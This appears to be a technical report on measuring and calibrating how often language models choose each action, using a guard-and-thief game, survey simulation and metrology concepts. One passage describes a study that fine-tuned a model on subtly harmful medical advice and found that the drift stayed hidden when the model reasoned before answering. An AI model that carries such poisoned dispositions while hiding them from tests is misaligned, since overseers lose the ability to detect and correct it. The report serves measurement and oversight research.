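# Calibrating a Language Model's Action Probabilities to a Target Distribution, and Keeping Them Calibrated

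## How a language model chooses an action, and why its probabilities matter

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers increasingly let these models act as well as write. The model's text names an action, such as a move in a game, a tool to run or a box to tick, and other software carries it out. Usually one action is best and the model should take it every time, but some tasks require it to vary its actions at particular rates. Calibrating a model's action probabilities means finding out how often it chooses each action, comparing that with how often it should, and closing the gap.

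Suppose a guard can watch only one of two doors each night. The goods behind door 1 are worth 3, and those behind door 2 are worth 1. A thief knows the guard's habits but not which door the guard will watch tonight. If the guard watches door 1 with probability q, the thief can expect 3(1 − q) from door 1 and q from door 2. At q = 0.75, both doors yield 0.75 on average. Any other value of q helps the thief. At q = 0.6, for example, door 1 yields 1.2. A language model in the guard's place should therefore watch door 1 on three nights in four, on average, in an order the thief can't predict. The probabilities that the actions should have, here 0.75 and 0.25, are called the target distribution.

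### From prompt to text

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A user or a program supplies some text, called a prompt, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the prompt "so long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15.

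The model computes these probabilities from logits. Each token in its vocabulary has one logit, a raw score that can be any number. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, so every probability is positive and they add up to 1. *JET* (2026) gives a version of this formula. Because the sum covers the full vocabulary, the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" need not add up to 1, even when the prompt allows no other answer.

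Most systems add a setting called temperature, T, which divides the logits before the softmax. The slides of the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture describe it as controlling the entropy, roughly the spread, of the next-token probabilities. With z(v) for the logit of token v:

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T), summing over all tokens u

Suppose the guard model replies with "1" or "2", every other token has negligible probability, and "1" has probability 0.75 at temperature T = 1. Lowering T to 0.5 squares the odds of "1", from 3:1 to 9:1, which raises its probability to 0.90. Raising T to 2 instead takes the square root of the original odds, which lowers the probability to about 0.63. As T approaches 0, the probability of "1" approaches 1.

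The software now draws a random number and uses it to pick a token according to the probabilities. It may first exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws only from the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total, such as 0.9. This can remove a rare action. For example, a guard who should watch door 2 one night in twenty would never watch it under nucleus sampling at 0.9.

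The system adds the chosen token to the context, which is all the text the model has so far, and repeats the cycle until the response ends. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats the prompt as fixing a distribution over complete messages, from which the system draws one. The neural network supplies only the probabilities, and the random draw happens outside it. If the guard is to watch door 1 at a rate of 0.75, the token probabilities have to produce that rate.

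### From text to action

Text does nothing until a program reads an action out of it. That program is the parser. Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, define it as a function from possible responses to possible actions, and they treat writing and parsing together as the agent's policy. The action distribution is the probability with which a model, given one prompt and fixed settings, ends up choosing each available action. For an action a and a prompt x:

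π(a | x) = Σ p(w | x), summing over all responses w that the parser reads as a

*What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) gives the same sum for any set of strings that share a meaning, and *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) gives it for agents' actions.

An action's probability can't always be read from a single token's probability, because an action may span several tokens and be worded in more than one way. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De et al., 2026) gives the example of "move left" and "move right", which begin with the same token, so the first token doesn't show the direction. In a made-up version of this example, a model starts its response with "move" with probability 0.9 and with "go" with probability 0.1. After "move" it continues with "left" at 0.7 and "right" at 0.3; after "go", with "left" at 0.2 and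 "right" at 0.8. The action *left* then has probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65. The temperature setting also applies to each token choice rather than to the action as a whole. At T = 0.5 the same model goes left with probability 0.84, whereas applying that temperature directly to the action probabilities, 0.65 and 0.35, would give 0.78.

The action distribution also depends on how strict the parser is. *From Text Decisions to Pixels* (2026) uses one that accepts an option letter alone on a line or after a phrase such as "The answer is". The parser rejects responses with conflicting answers, letters outside the range or no answer. On one set of science questions, the study compared the parsed answers with those obtained by comparing the candidate letters' logits directly. The two methods disagreed on 55 questions, even though the candidate letters had exactly the same logits under both.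 In all 55, the written response was invalid, usually because it named a letter that was not an option.

The action probabilities also depend on how the surrounding program handles unreadable responses. Say a guard model names door 1 in 70% of its responses, door 2 in 20%, and nothing readable in the rest. If the program retries until it gets a valid answer, the guard will watch door 1 with probability 0.78. If the program falls back on door 2 instead, that probability is 0.70. Some systems avoid the problem by constrained decoding, which sets the probability of every token that would break the required format to zero and rescales the others. Fujikawa and colleagues found that this hardly changed the scores of recorded actions in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, across six models. The effect could be much larger for a model that often strays from the format.

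Many models write out some reasoning before they answer. The probability of an action is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are far too many to list. Rahn and colleagues gave a model two buttons to choose between and asked for a written thought before each press. After each token of the thought, they had the model complete the response 20 times and used the results to estimate the probability that it would press the first button. Early in the run they examined, individual words of the thought shifted that probability, but by the seventeenth round the thought made no difference to the choice.

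Estimating a reasoning model's action distribution requires running the model many times and counting how often it chooses each action. The probabilities of its first token do not measure its final answer, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes. The token probabilities at the answer do not give the distribution by themselves either. Gu and colleagues observe that the reasoning may already have committed the model to one option by then.

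When the whole answer is one token, that token's probability can approximate how often the model would give the answer over many identical requests, according to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), which also warns that the first token may be the start of a comment instead. Another shortcut is to supply one wording per action and compute the probability of each. Every token multiplies the total by a number below 1, so longer wordings tend to score lower whatever their merit. *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (2024) addresses this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens or words. That may rank the actions more fairly, but the adjusted scores are no longer the rates at which the model would produce those wordings when generating freely.

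### Training, templates and context

Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a base model by training it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, first with examples of instructions and good responses, then commonly with rewards for responses that people prefer.

Wagner and Abend explain why this second stage matters when a model must choose actions at set rates. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data, but a model that must give the best answer does better by putting all its probability on one option. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, always predicting heads is right 75% of the time, while predicting heads on a random 75% of tosses is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). In practice, a penalty during preference training keeps the model close to its earlier distribution,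 so it rarely puts all its probability on one option. Still, *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that a post-trained model had a far stronger preference for particular first tokens than its base model, though the comparison does not show which stage of post-training caused the difference.

A prompt template is the fixed wording and layout into which a program inserts the details of each case. Jurafsky and Martin show one for judging whether a review is positive or negative. It lists the choices as (P) and (N) and ends with an opening parenthesis, so the next token will very probably be P or N. The context can also include worked examples, earlier conversation turns, and a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's text. Any of this can change the action distribution even if the request stays the same.

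### Who needs set rates

The guard is playing a mixed strategy, a rule that picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities. In Gu and colleagues' version, a security agent can inspect one of four servers at a time. An attacker who has watched the agent attacks the server it inspects least often, and succeeds with probability 1 minus that server's inspection rate. The agent does best by inspecting all four equally often, which limits the attacker's success rate to 75%. If the agent never inspects one of the servers, the attacker always succeeds, and the models that Gu and colleagues tested came close to that.

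Researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents instead want the model's answers to match the distribution of people's answers. If 60% of a country's people agree with a statement, about 60% of the simulated respondents should too. A model that always gives the majority answer leaves out the minority. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) gets the model's answer distribution directly, by rescaling the probabilities of the option letters to add up to 1.

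Writers of multiple-choice exams need the correct answer to fall on A, B, C and D about equally often, or students can score by guessing the most common letter. People who make synthetic data (artificial examples for training or testing other systems) often send a model the same prompt thousands of times and need the results to differ. Chandar Research Lab's *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* gives the example of a model that is asked for a random weekday and answers Wednesday most of the time.

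### Four kinds of miscalibration

"Calibration" has several meanings in work on language models. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts calibration failures into four kinds, by which quantity is off and what it should match.

| Kind | Quantity | What it should match | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Rates of sampled outcomes | A distribution stated explicitly | GPT-4o, asked for a random number from 1 to 10, may answer 7 over 60% of the time |
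| Semantic | Confidence in a claim | How often such claims are correct | A confident statement that "strawberry" contains two Rs |
| Distributional | Spread over valid outputs | A reference distribution for the task or population | A Black character whose speech shrinks to a few stock expressions |
| Metacognitive | Estimate of the model's own competence, or of an action's value | Actual success or benefit | Nearly a thousand tokens of reasoning about 2 + 3 |

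This report is about probabilistic miscalibration, where the target distribution is specified. Hu and colleagues distinguish it from distributional miscalibration, where the target must first be estimated. Simulating survey respondents can involve either kind, depending on whether the prompt states the percentages. The terminology is not settled. For example, Chandar Research Lab uses "distributional calibration" for matching a specified distribution, which is the probabilistic kind in the table.

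The semantic kind covers confidence calibration, which is what most of the literature means by "calibration". A model's confidence is calibrated if a fraction t of the answers it gives with confidence t are correct. A model can meet this standard perfectly and still not choose actions at set rates. For example, a model asked every night which door a thief will try might always answer "door 1, 75% sure" and be right three nights in four, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But if the same model guards the doors and watches door 1 every night, the thief will take door 2.

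Hu and colleagues argue that all four kinds stem from a model's inability to represent its own uncertainty. This is hard to accept as stated for the probabilistic kind, because the prompt gives the guard model the rate and leaves it nothing to be uncertain about. They also cite work in which models told a coin's bias could repeat the figure correctly, yet their token probabilities did not match it. That looks like a failure to act on a number the model was given, which a remedy for overconfident answers may not fix.

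### When a random number generator is enough

If someone can list the actions and write down the target as numbers, a program should make the choice. For the guard, it can draw a random number between 0 and 1, then pick door 1 if the number is below 0.75 and door 2 otherwise. A program can also choose among the four servers, and for the exam it can draw a letter and tell the model where to put the correct answer. These examples are still useful for testing a model, because the target is known exactly and any departure from it beyond chance must come from the model or its parser.

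The surrounding program should make the draw, because problems return when the model writes and runs its own sampling code. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models do this, they kept getting the same outcomes, apparently because the environment that ran the code restarted its generator from the same seed, or starting value, each time. Telling the models to seed the generator from the clock helped, but the older models did not always do so, and calls made at almost the same moment could still favour certain numbers. Gu and colleagues suggest giving the model a sampler to call that keeps its state between calls.

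A generator alone cannot choose an action when nobody has listed the possible actions. A request for a random city doesn't specify what counts as a city or whether Tokyo should come up more often than a village, and a story can continue in more ways than anyone could write down. In other tasks, the actions are clear but the target distribution is not stated. A simulated voter should answer as similar people do, and an agent exploring an unfamiliar environment has to work out how often to take each action from what it has seen so far.

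In an intermediate approach, the model lists the options with their probabilities, and a program samples one. This suits short lists, but the stated probabilities may not add up to 1, as Wagner and Abend point out, and a complicated distribution is hard to describe in words. The approach also relies on the model to list every worthwhile option and give each the right probability.

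## Two meanings of calibration and how they fit together

In statistics, calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In metrology, the science of measurement, it is a comparison between a device and a reference. Making a model choose actions at set rates requires both ideas. The statistical one defines what it means for a rate to be right, and the metrological one covers how to establish this for particular conditions, with a known margin of error, and how long the result holds.

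### The statistical meaning

Take all the cases to which someone has given probability p. The probabilities are calibrated if the event happens in a fraction p of those cases, whatever the value of p. A weather forecaster meets this standard if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, on 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on. With P for the stated probability and Y = 1 when the event happens:

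Pr(Y = 1 | P = p) = p

In confidence calibration, the event is that the model's answer is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that calibration is a property of a population of predictions and is separate from accuracy.

For actions, the event is the choice of a particular action, and p is the rate at which the model should choose it. A tester would take all the nights when the guard should watch door 1 with probability 0.75 and check that it watched door 1 on about 75% of them.

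A guard can pass that check and still have the wrong rate every night. Suppose its prompt comes in two versions, used equally often. Context X begins with a report of a quiet week, and context Y begins with a report of a break-in. The guard always watches door 1 in X and watches it half the time in Y, so its overall rate is 0.75. A thief who can't tell X from Y gains nothing, since each door still yields 0.75 on average. But a thief who can tell them apart will choose door 2 in X, which always yields 1, and door 1 in Y, which yields 1.5 on average. That thief averages 1.25 overall, two-thirds more than the 0.75 they would get if the guard had the right rate in both contexts.

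The record of earlier nights can also be a context. A guard that watches door 1 for three nights, then door 2 for one, and repeats, watches door 1 at a rate of exactly 0.75. A thief who has noticed the pattern steals 1 on each of the first three nights and 3 on the fourth, an average of 1.5 per night.

Expected calibration error, a common measure of confidence calibration, has a similar weakness. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, a model can push this error toward zero by giving every item the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between probability and outcome, does not have this flaw. But it can't be applied to actions unchanged, because it assumes that the forecaster sets the probabilities but not the outcomes. If the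 target of 0.75 for door 1 is the forecast and the guard's own choices are the outcomes, a guard with the right rate scores 0.1875 on average, while one that always watches door 1 gets a better (lower) score of 0.0625.

### The metrological meaning

The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (International Organization of Legal Metrology [OIML], 2012), which eight organisations maintain jointly, defines calibration as a two-step operation performed under specified conditions. The first step relates the values of measurement standards to a measuring device's readings for them, with the uncertainty of both. The second step uses that relation to work out how to turn a later reading into a measurement result.

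For example, a technician puts a thermometer into a bath whose temperature is 50.0 ± 0.1 °C, and the thermometer reads 50.4 °C. In step one, the technician records this. In step two, the technician derives a rule to subtract 0.4 °C from readings near 50 °C. This calibrates the thermometer without changing it.

Changing the thermometer so that it reads 50.0 would be an adjustment. People often call both operations "calibration", but OIML distinguishes them. Calibration has to come before adjustment, and an adjusted device usually needs calibrating again. In the guard's case, finding that the model watches door 1 on 90% of nights is part of calibration, and rewriting the prompt to lower that percentage is an adjustment. The old measurement doesn't apply to the new prompt, so the tester has to measure again. Both sets of results are worth keeping, since the earlier ones show how the guard was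 behaving while people relied on it.

A measurement standard is a reference with a stated value and uncertainty. One of the vocabulary's examples is a one-kilogram mass with a standard uncertainty of 3 micrograms. Most users don't have access to the best standards, so they rely on traceability, a documented and unbroken chain of calibrations that links a result to a reference. A shop's scale might be calibrated against a laboratory's weights, and those against a national standard. Each calibration in the chain adds uncertainty. OIML warns that traceability does not ensure that the uncertainty is small enough for a given purpose, or that nobody made a mistake.

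Measurement uncertainty describes the spread of values that could reasonably be attributed to the quantity, given the information used. It can be expressed as a standard deviation or as an interval with a stated probability of containing the true value. Metrologists estimate part of it from statistical analysis of repeated measurements and the rest from other information, such as a calibration certificate or the device's known drift. They have recently debated whether to redefine uncertainty as the doubt that remains after measuring. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the joint committee responsible for the vocabulary kept the existing definition in the draft fourth edition that it sent out for a vote.

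A calibration also holds only for the conditions under which it was done, such as a range of room temperatures, and it may become inaccurate later if the device drifts.

On its own, however, the metrological meaning doesn't require a device to be close to any target. A thermometer that reads 0.4 too high is usable once its owner knows the error. A guard that watches door 1 on 90% of nights is well characterised in the same sense, but the thief can take door 2 every night and make 0.9 on average. Just as the thermometer's owner corrects readings, a program could correct the guard's choices afterwards by randomly switching one in six choices of door 1 to door 2, which would lower the rate for door 1 to 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75. But that program would need a random number generator, which could have chosen the door in the first place, and the correction would be wrong in any context where the guard's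 own rate was not 0.9.

The metrological definition also depends on the statistical one for a quantity to compare with the standard. A single temperature reading can be checked against a standard, but a single choice of door can't show whether the model chooses that door with probability 0.75.

### A combined definition

The two meanings can be joined as follows. The result is a synthesis, not an established standard. A model's action probabilities are calibrated for a declared set of conditions C and a declared period if, for every condition c in C and every time t in the period,

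TV(πₜ(· | c), τ(· | c)) ≤ ε,

and the evidence supports this with a stated level of confidence. Here πₜ is the model's action distribution at time t, τ is the target distribution and ε is the tolerance, the largest departure from the target that the use allows. TV is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. With two doors, it is simply the difference between the actual and intended probabilities of door 1. The guard that behaves differently in X and Y has a TV of 0.25 in each, although its average behaviour has a TV of 0.

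A declaration for the guard might read:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conditions | One model version, temperature 1, reasoning off, one parser, prompts X and Y |
| Target | Door 1 with probability 0.75, door 2 with probability 0.25, in both contexts |
| Tolerance | TV of 0.05 |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Period | 1 to 30 June, ending early if the model version changes |

The declaration should list every condition that could plausibly change the action distribution, including settings that look like technical details. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and then tested it on other questions. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when 75% of the advice was harmful, and a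 change appeared only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same trained models' answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A declaration that named the model version but left out the reasoning setting would combine two quite different patterns of behaviour.

The target τ can vary with the condition c. For example, if the goods behind the two doors were worth the same, the guard should watch each door half the time.

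The right **tolerance** depends on how much harm an error would do. If the guard watches door 1 with probability 0.70 instead of 0.75, the thief can make 0.90 on average by going for door 1. At 0.80, the thief does best at door 2 and makes 0.80 on average. A tolerance of 0.05 therefore limits the thief to 0.90, compared with 0.75 against a perfect guard. TV is the same for both errors, although watching door 1 too rarely adds three times as much to the thief's average as watching it too often. Someone who cares about this difference could set a separate limit in each direction.

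The vocabulary uses slightly different terms. OIML calls the largest error allowed in a measuring instrument its maximum permissible error, and advises against calling this a tolerance. It uses "verification" to mean providing evidence that something meets a stated requirement. Strictly speaking, calibration measures how far the guard is from its target, and verification establishes whether that distance is within the limit.

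**Confidence.** A sample can show the right rate even when the model's true rate is outside the tolerance. Suppose a tester makes 100 requests in context X and the guard chooses door 1 in 75 of them. The 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.83, so the true rate could still be outside the permitted range of 0.70 to 0.80. If the guard chooses door 1 in 300 of 400 requests, the interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.79, which is entirely within that range. A test that only requires finding no significant difference from the target would pass the guard in both cases, and such a test is easiest to pass with very little data. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) recommends the stricter rule that the whole interval must fall within a band fixed in advance. When a test detects no change, Kaplan also reports how large a change it could have missed.

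The model has to pass a separate test in every condition. Adding conditions makes a good model more likely to fail overall, and it doesn't help a bad model pass, because a bad model still has to pass in the conditions where it is off target. If a good model has a 90% chance of passing in each of 20 conditions, and the results are independent, it has only a 12% chance of passing in all of them. Longer lists of conditions therefore require more data in each condition.

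Calibration is tested at particular moments, so a claim that a model stayed calibrated between tests assumes that nothing relevant changed. If a model matched its target in March and the provider updated it in April, the March result is not evidence about June. Kaplan notes that providers change models without renaming them, so users may not be able to tell from the name that a model was updated. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends re-running a fixed set of test items whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or decoding settings change.

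### Models as instruments and as sources

Several parts of this approach come from published work that applies measurement ideas to language models. In Kaplan's study, a set of test questions is the instrument and the model is the thing it measures. Kaplan compares the instrument to a laboratory scale, which people test by weighing the same object twice and by weighing objects of known weight before they trust it. The first check corresponds to a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. The second uses a series of models trained on known amounts of harmful advice. Kaplan also distinguishes the model's noise from that of the AI judge scoring its answers. Most of the noise came from the model, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would.

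Zhu and Zhang instead treat a model as the instrument, in their case a judge that ranked ten candidates at a time. They sent it 100 requests, then sent byte-identical copies at least a day later. The judge gave the same full ranking for only 78 of them, although Zhu and Zhang had required 99% agreement. In follow-up tests, requests repeated on the same day agreed about as often as those repeated on different days (80.5% and 80.0%), so the passage of time did not cause the disagreement. Zhu and Zhang found similar instability at four providers. They conclude that a model's name does not identify a fixed instrument, and that testers should measure the noise before setting a threshold.

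Unlike either of these, the guard supplies actions at a rate, which makes it more like a calibrated source than a meter. OIML calls a device that supplies known quantities a "material measure", and its examples include standard weights, signal generators and certified reference materials. A tester can check the guard by asking for a rate of 0.75 and counting the choices, much as a technician checks a signal generator by setting the dial and measuring the output. The OIML vocabulary also has an entry for changes in the supplied value when an outside influence changes, which is close to what happens between contexts X and Y. Applying these terms to a model with a target distribution is part of this report's synthesis and does not come from Kaplan or from Zhu and Zhang.

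Treating the model as a source changes what counts as a fault. Zhu and Zhang's judge is wrong to give different answers to identical requests, but the guard should vary its answers and keep only the rate of each answer constant. A null test for the guard would therefore compare the rates in two batches of requests and check that they differ by no more than chance allows.

### Limits of the analogy

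A bottle of reference gas has practically the same composition every time someone draws from it, whereas the guard picks one door at random each night. Over 100 nights, even a perfectly calibrated guard will usually watch door 1 between about 67 and 83 times. More requests give a better estimate of the rate, but they don't make the next choice less random, and it should stay random. A radioactive source for testing detectors is more like the guard, because its atoms decay at random moments but at a known average rate.

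The prompt causes a more serious difficulty. A technician can change a signal generator's dial setting, which is the input, while holding the room temperature, an operating condition, fixed. But the guard's prompt contains both the requested rate and everything that might interfere with it. Zhu and Zhang ran into this problem in an earlier version of their study, in which a model judged partial solutions to arithmetic problems by answering A or B. They swapped which letter meant "correct", a change of notation that should have made no difference, and the ranking of the solutions tended to reverse, with a median rank correlation of −0.63 between the two versions.

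Prompts also lack the natural order that operating conditions such as temperature have. A device that works at 15 °C and at 25 °C will probably work at 20 °C, so its maker can declare a range. With prompts, a tester has to either list the exact prompts that the calibration covers or define a population of prompts and test a random sample. The sample can support a claim about most prompts in the population, but not about every one.

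There is also no institute that keeps a standard for action distributions. Testers can supply part of one themselves, because a target of 0.75 is exact by definition and a random number generator can produce it closely enough for almost any purpose. To check that the parser and counting program used on the model's choices add no error, they can run the generator's choices through them too. But there is no agreed set of prompts and procedures, so two laboratories that each report a TV of 0.03 may have measured different things.

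Targets estimated from data are also uncertain. If 60% of 1,000 randomly chosen survey respondents agree with a statement, the figure for the whole population is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way. A tolerance of 2 points for a model that simulates those respondents would be smaller than the uncertainty in the target.

The lack of common standards extends beyond action probabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current measurement in AI risk assessment as generally lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision. Metrologists are only beginning to work on this problem. JCGM's working group on uncertainty held a workshop in November 2025 to understand how it could contribute, and one conclusion was that metrology and AI need a shared terminology.

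Metrology may not be the best model for this work. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that metrology suits physical signals from hardware, while measuring behaviour such as scheming or collusion may have more in common with psychometrics, the measurement of psychological traits. This objection matters less for the guard, because we can count how often it names door 1 without measuring any hidden trait. It matters more for a simulated voter, whose answers are supposed to represent the opinions of real people. Such a model could match the target percentages exactly and still poorly predict how those people would answer the next question.

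## Choosing the target distribution and defining the actions

Before measuring a model's action probabilities, a tester has to decide what they should be. The target can come from an explicit instruction, from the analysis of a game or other decision problem, or from what people do. These sources can give very different targets for the same task.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, studied a game in which one player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Row wants the choices to match (Top with Left, Bottom with Right) and Column wants them to differ. In one version, a match on Top pays Row four times as much as a match on Bottom. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, Row still chooses Top half the time. But 96% of the people who played this version in an earlier experiment chose Top, and six language models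 that reasoned before answering chose it in 95% to 99.7% of their replies. The models are therefore well calibrated if the goal is to simulate those people, but their probability of choosing Top is off by nearly 0.5 if the goal is to play the game well, with the equilibrium as the target.

### Stated probabilities

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave a model targets such as A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. A stated target has no sampling error, but its meaning can be unclear. "Usually watch door 1" gives no number. "Watch door 1 three nights in four" could mean choosing door 1 independently each night with probability 0.75, or watching it on exactly three of every four nights.

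Actions with a target probability of zero need separate treatment. Another of Jang and colleagues' targets gave options 1 and 5 half the probability each and options 2, 3 and 4 zero probability. A TV tolerance of 0.05 would let a model choose the forbidden options up to 5% of the time. If an action must never happen, the surrounding program should block it.

### Probabilities derived from a game

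The made-up guard's target is one case of a general formula. Let v₁ and v₂ be the values of the goods behind the two doors, and q, as before, the probability that the guard watches door 1. The thief can expect v₁(1 − q) from door 1 and v₂q from door 2. Raising q makes door 1 less attractive and door 2 more so, which means that the thief's better option is worth least where the two are equal:

q* = v₁ / (v₁ + v₂)

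With goods worth 3 and 1, both q* and the expected loss per night, v₁v₂ / (v₁ + v₂), are 0.75.

This target depends on the accuracy of the numbers and assumptions used to derive it. If the goods behind door 1 could be worth from 2.5 to 3.5, the right rate is between 0.71 and 0.78, and testing the model cannot narrow that range. The derivation also assumes that the thief learns the guard's rate and exploits it. If the thief instead always tries door 1, the guard should always watch that door.

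The loss also gives a way to set the tolerance. Each 0.01 of error adds 0.03 to the loss below the target but only 0.01 above it. An owner who will accept an extra loss of c per night can therefore allow

0.75 − c/3 ≤ q ≤ 0.75 + c

For c = 0.06, the range is 0.73 to 0.81. A single limit on TV would have to be 0.02. The tolerance of 0.05 in the earlier declaration means accepting an extra loss of 0.15, which would allow the guard to watch door 1 on up to 90% of nights.

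Since the two errors lead to different losses, 0.75 may not be the best rate to aim for. Suppose the model's actual rate can differ from the requested rate by up to 0.05. If we aim for 0.75, the rate could fall to 0.70, which gives a loss of 0.90. If we aim for 0.775, the rate stays between 0.725 and 0.825, and the loss is at most 0.825.

Foster also measured how much an opponent could gain from a model's errors. Foster used half of each model's replies to pick the opponent's best response and the other half to calculate that response's payoff, so that chance patterns would not inflate the gain. Even with a random number generator available, four of the six models would have let an opponent earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. For the guard, that would be an extra loss of 0.03 to 0.11.

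So far the thief's gain has equalled the guard's loss. When they differ, a small deviation from the best rate can cause a large loss. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) studied games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. This kind of analysis is used to plan patrols at Los Angeles airport and in the US Coast Guard. They proved that for almost all payoffs the leader's best commitment is either a single action or an unstable mixture. A mixture is unstable if the follower has another response that is equally good for the follower but worse for the leader. Games in which one side's gain is the other's loss are an exception.

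In some games, the tolerance has to be known before the target can be set. Suppose the thief in the guard example can resell the goods behind door 1 for only 2, although losing them still costs the owner 3. The thief is now indifferent at q = 2/3, where the owner loses 0.67 on average if the thief picks door 2 and 1 if the thief picks door 1. If the guard aims at 2/3 and falls 0.05 short, the thief prefers door 1 and the owner's average loss rises to 1.15. If the guard aims at 0.72 instead, the thief still prefers door 2 despite an error of 0.05 either way, and the average loss is at most 0.77.

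### Frequencies observed in people

Human behaviour is the right target for a simulation, even where an equilibrium exists. In *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026), 4,500 people played 1,500 new games. Simulated players with prompts fitted to earlier human data gave people's actual choices 1.38 times as much probability as the equilibrium did. With only about three people per game, the data can support a comparison averaged over many games, but not a target for any one game.

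Sampling error is the easiest uncertainty to quantify. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, give the expected squared error of a random sample of n people, summed over the answer options, as

V/n, where V = Σ θₖ(1 − θₖ)

and θₖ is the true share choosing option k. For a 60/40 split, 100 respondents give a typical error of 4.9 percentage points per option. Halving it takes 400.

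Real samples also need weighting. In a made-up survey of 1,000 people, the young are 15% of respondents but 30% of the population. If 80% of them agree with a statement and 50% of everyone else does, the raw figure is 54.5%. Counting each young respondent twice and everyone else 0.82 times gives 59%, which is the right target. Weighting increases sampling error because some answers now count for more than others. Statisticians express this as a design effect d, which makes the effective sample size n/d instead of n. Here d is about 1.18, so the effective sample size is about 850. Bang and colleagues warn that a pollster's methods can introduce further errors, which neither this formula nor a larger sample removes.

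Using the wrong population is a bigger mistake. Bang and colleagues express the accuracy of any substitute for the true distribution as the size of the random sample of respondents that would be equally accurate. The table gives some of their results, with the typical error of a sample that size on a 60/40 question. The rows come from different sets of questions, so they are only roughly comparable.

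| Substitute for the true distribution | Worth in respondents | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same question and population, typically 12 days earlier | 286 | 3 |
| National result, used for broad groups such as men or women | 179 | 4 |
| National result, used for any of 20 groups | 15 | 13 |
| Another population's answer to the same question | 10 | 15 |
| One language model's estimate, across 16 models | 6 to 23 | 20 to 10 |

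Responses from a few dozen members of a subgroup can therefore be a better target for simulating that subgroup than a national poll of thousands.

The choice of target also depends on whether the model is supposed to represent a population or a person. If 60% of people agree with a statement, six in ten may always agree and the rest never, or each person may agree on some occasions and not others. A survey that asks each person once can't distinguish these cases. Jang and colleagues asked a model the same question 50 times in the role of the same made-up respondent, and in 57 of 100 combinations of respondent and question the answer never changed. They count this as a failure to sample, but a person with a firm opinion would also give the same answer every time. Their population-level result is better evidence of failure. The pooled answers of 100 simulated respondents had an average TV distance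 of 0.46 from the real survey. Drawing the respondents' profiles from the people who had answered each question, using the survey's weights, did not help (0.48).

A model can also match a population well but its individual members poorly. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave three models real people's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had the models fill in another. Across 139 pairs of questionnaires, the relationships between simulated scores tracked the real ones fairly well, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.73. But the simulated scores correlated with the same people's real scores at only 0.15 to 0.21 on average. Relationships calculated from 40 real people agreed with those from the full panel of 2,058 at 0.81, so even a perfect simulation of those 40 would have scored no higher than that on the first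 measure.

### Using survey data to correct a model

Human data can reveal errors in a model's opinion distributions and also help correct them. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, made such corrections without changing the model. They took 92 questions from three surveys, obtained answer distributions from 15 models, and paired the model's share for each answer with the human share. For example, if the model's share for "a lot" was 0.6 and the human share was 0.25, those two numbers formed one training example. They trained a regression to predict the human share from the model's share, then rescaled the predictions to add up to 1. They trained it on 80% of the questions and reported results on a held-out 10%.

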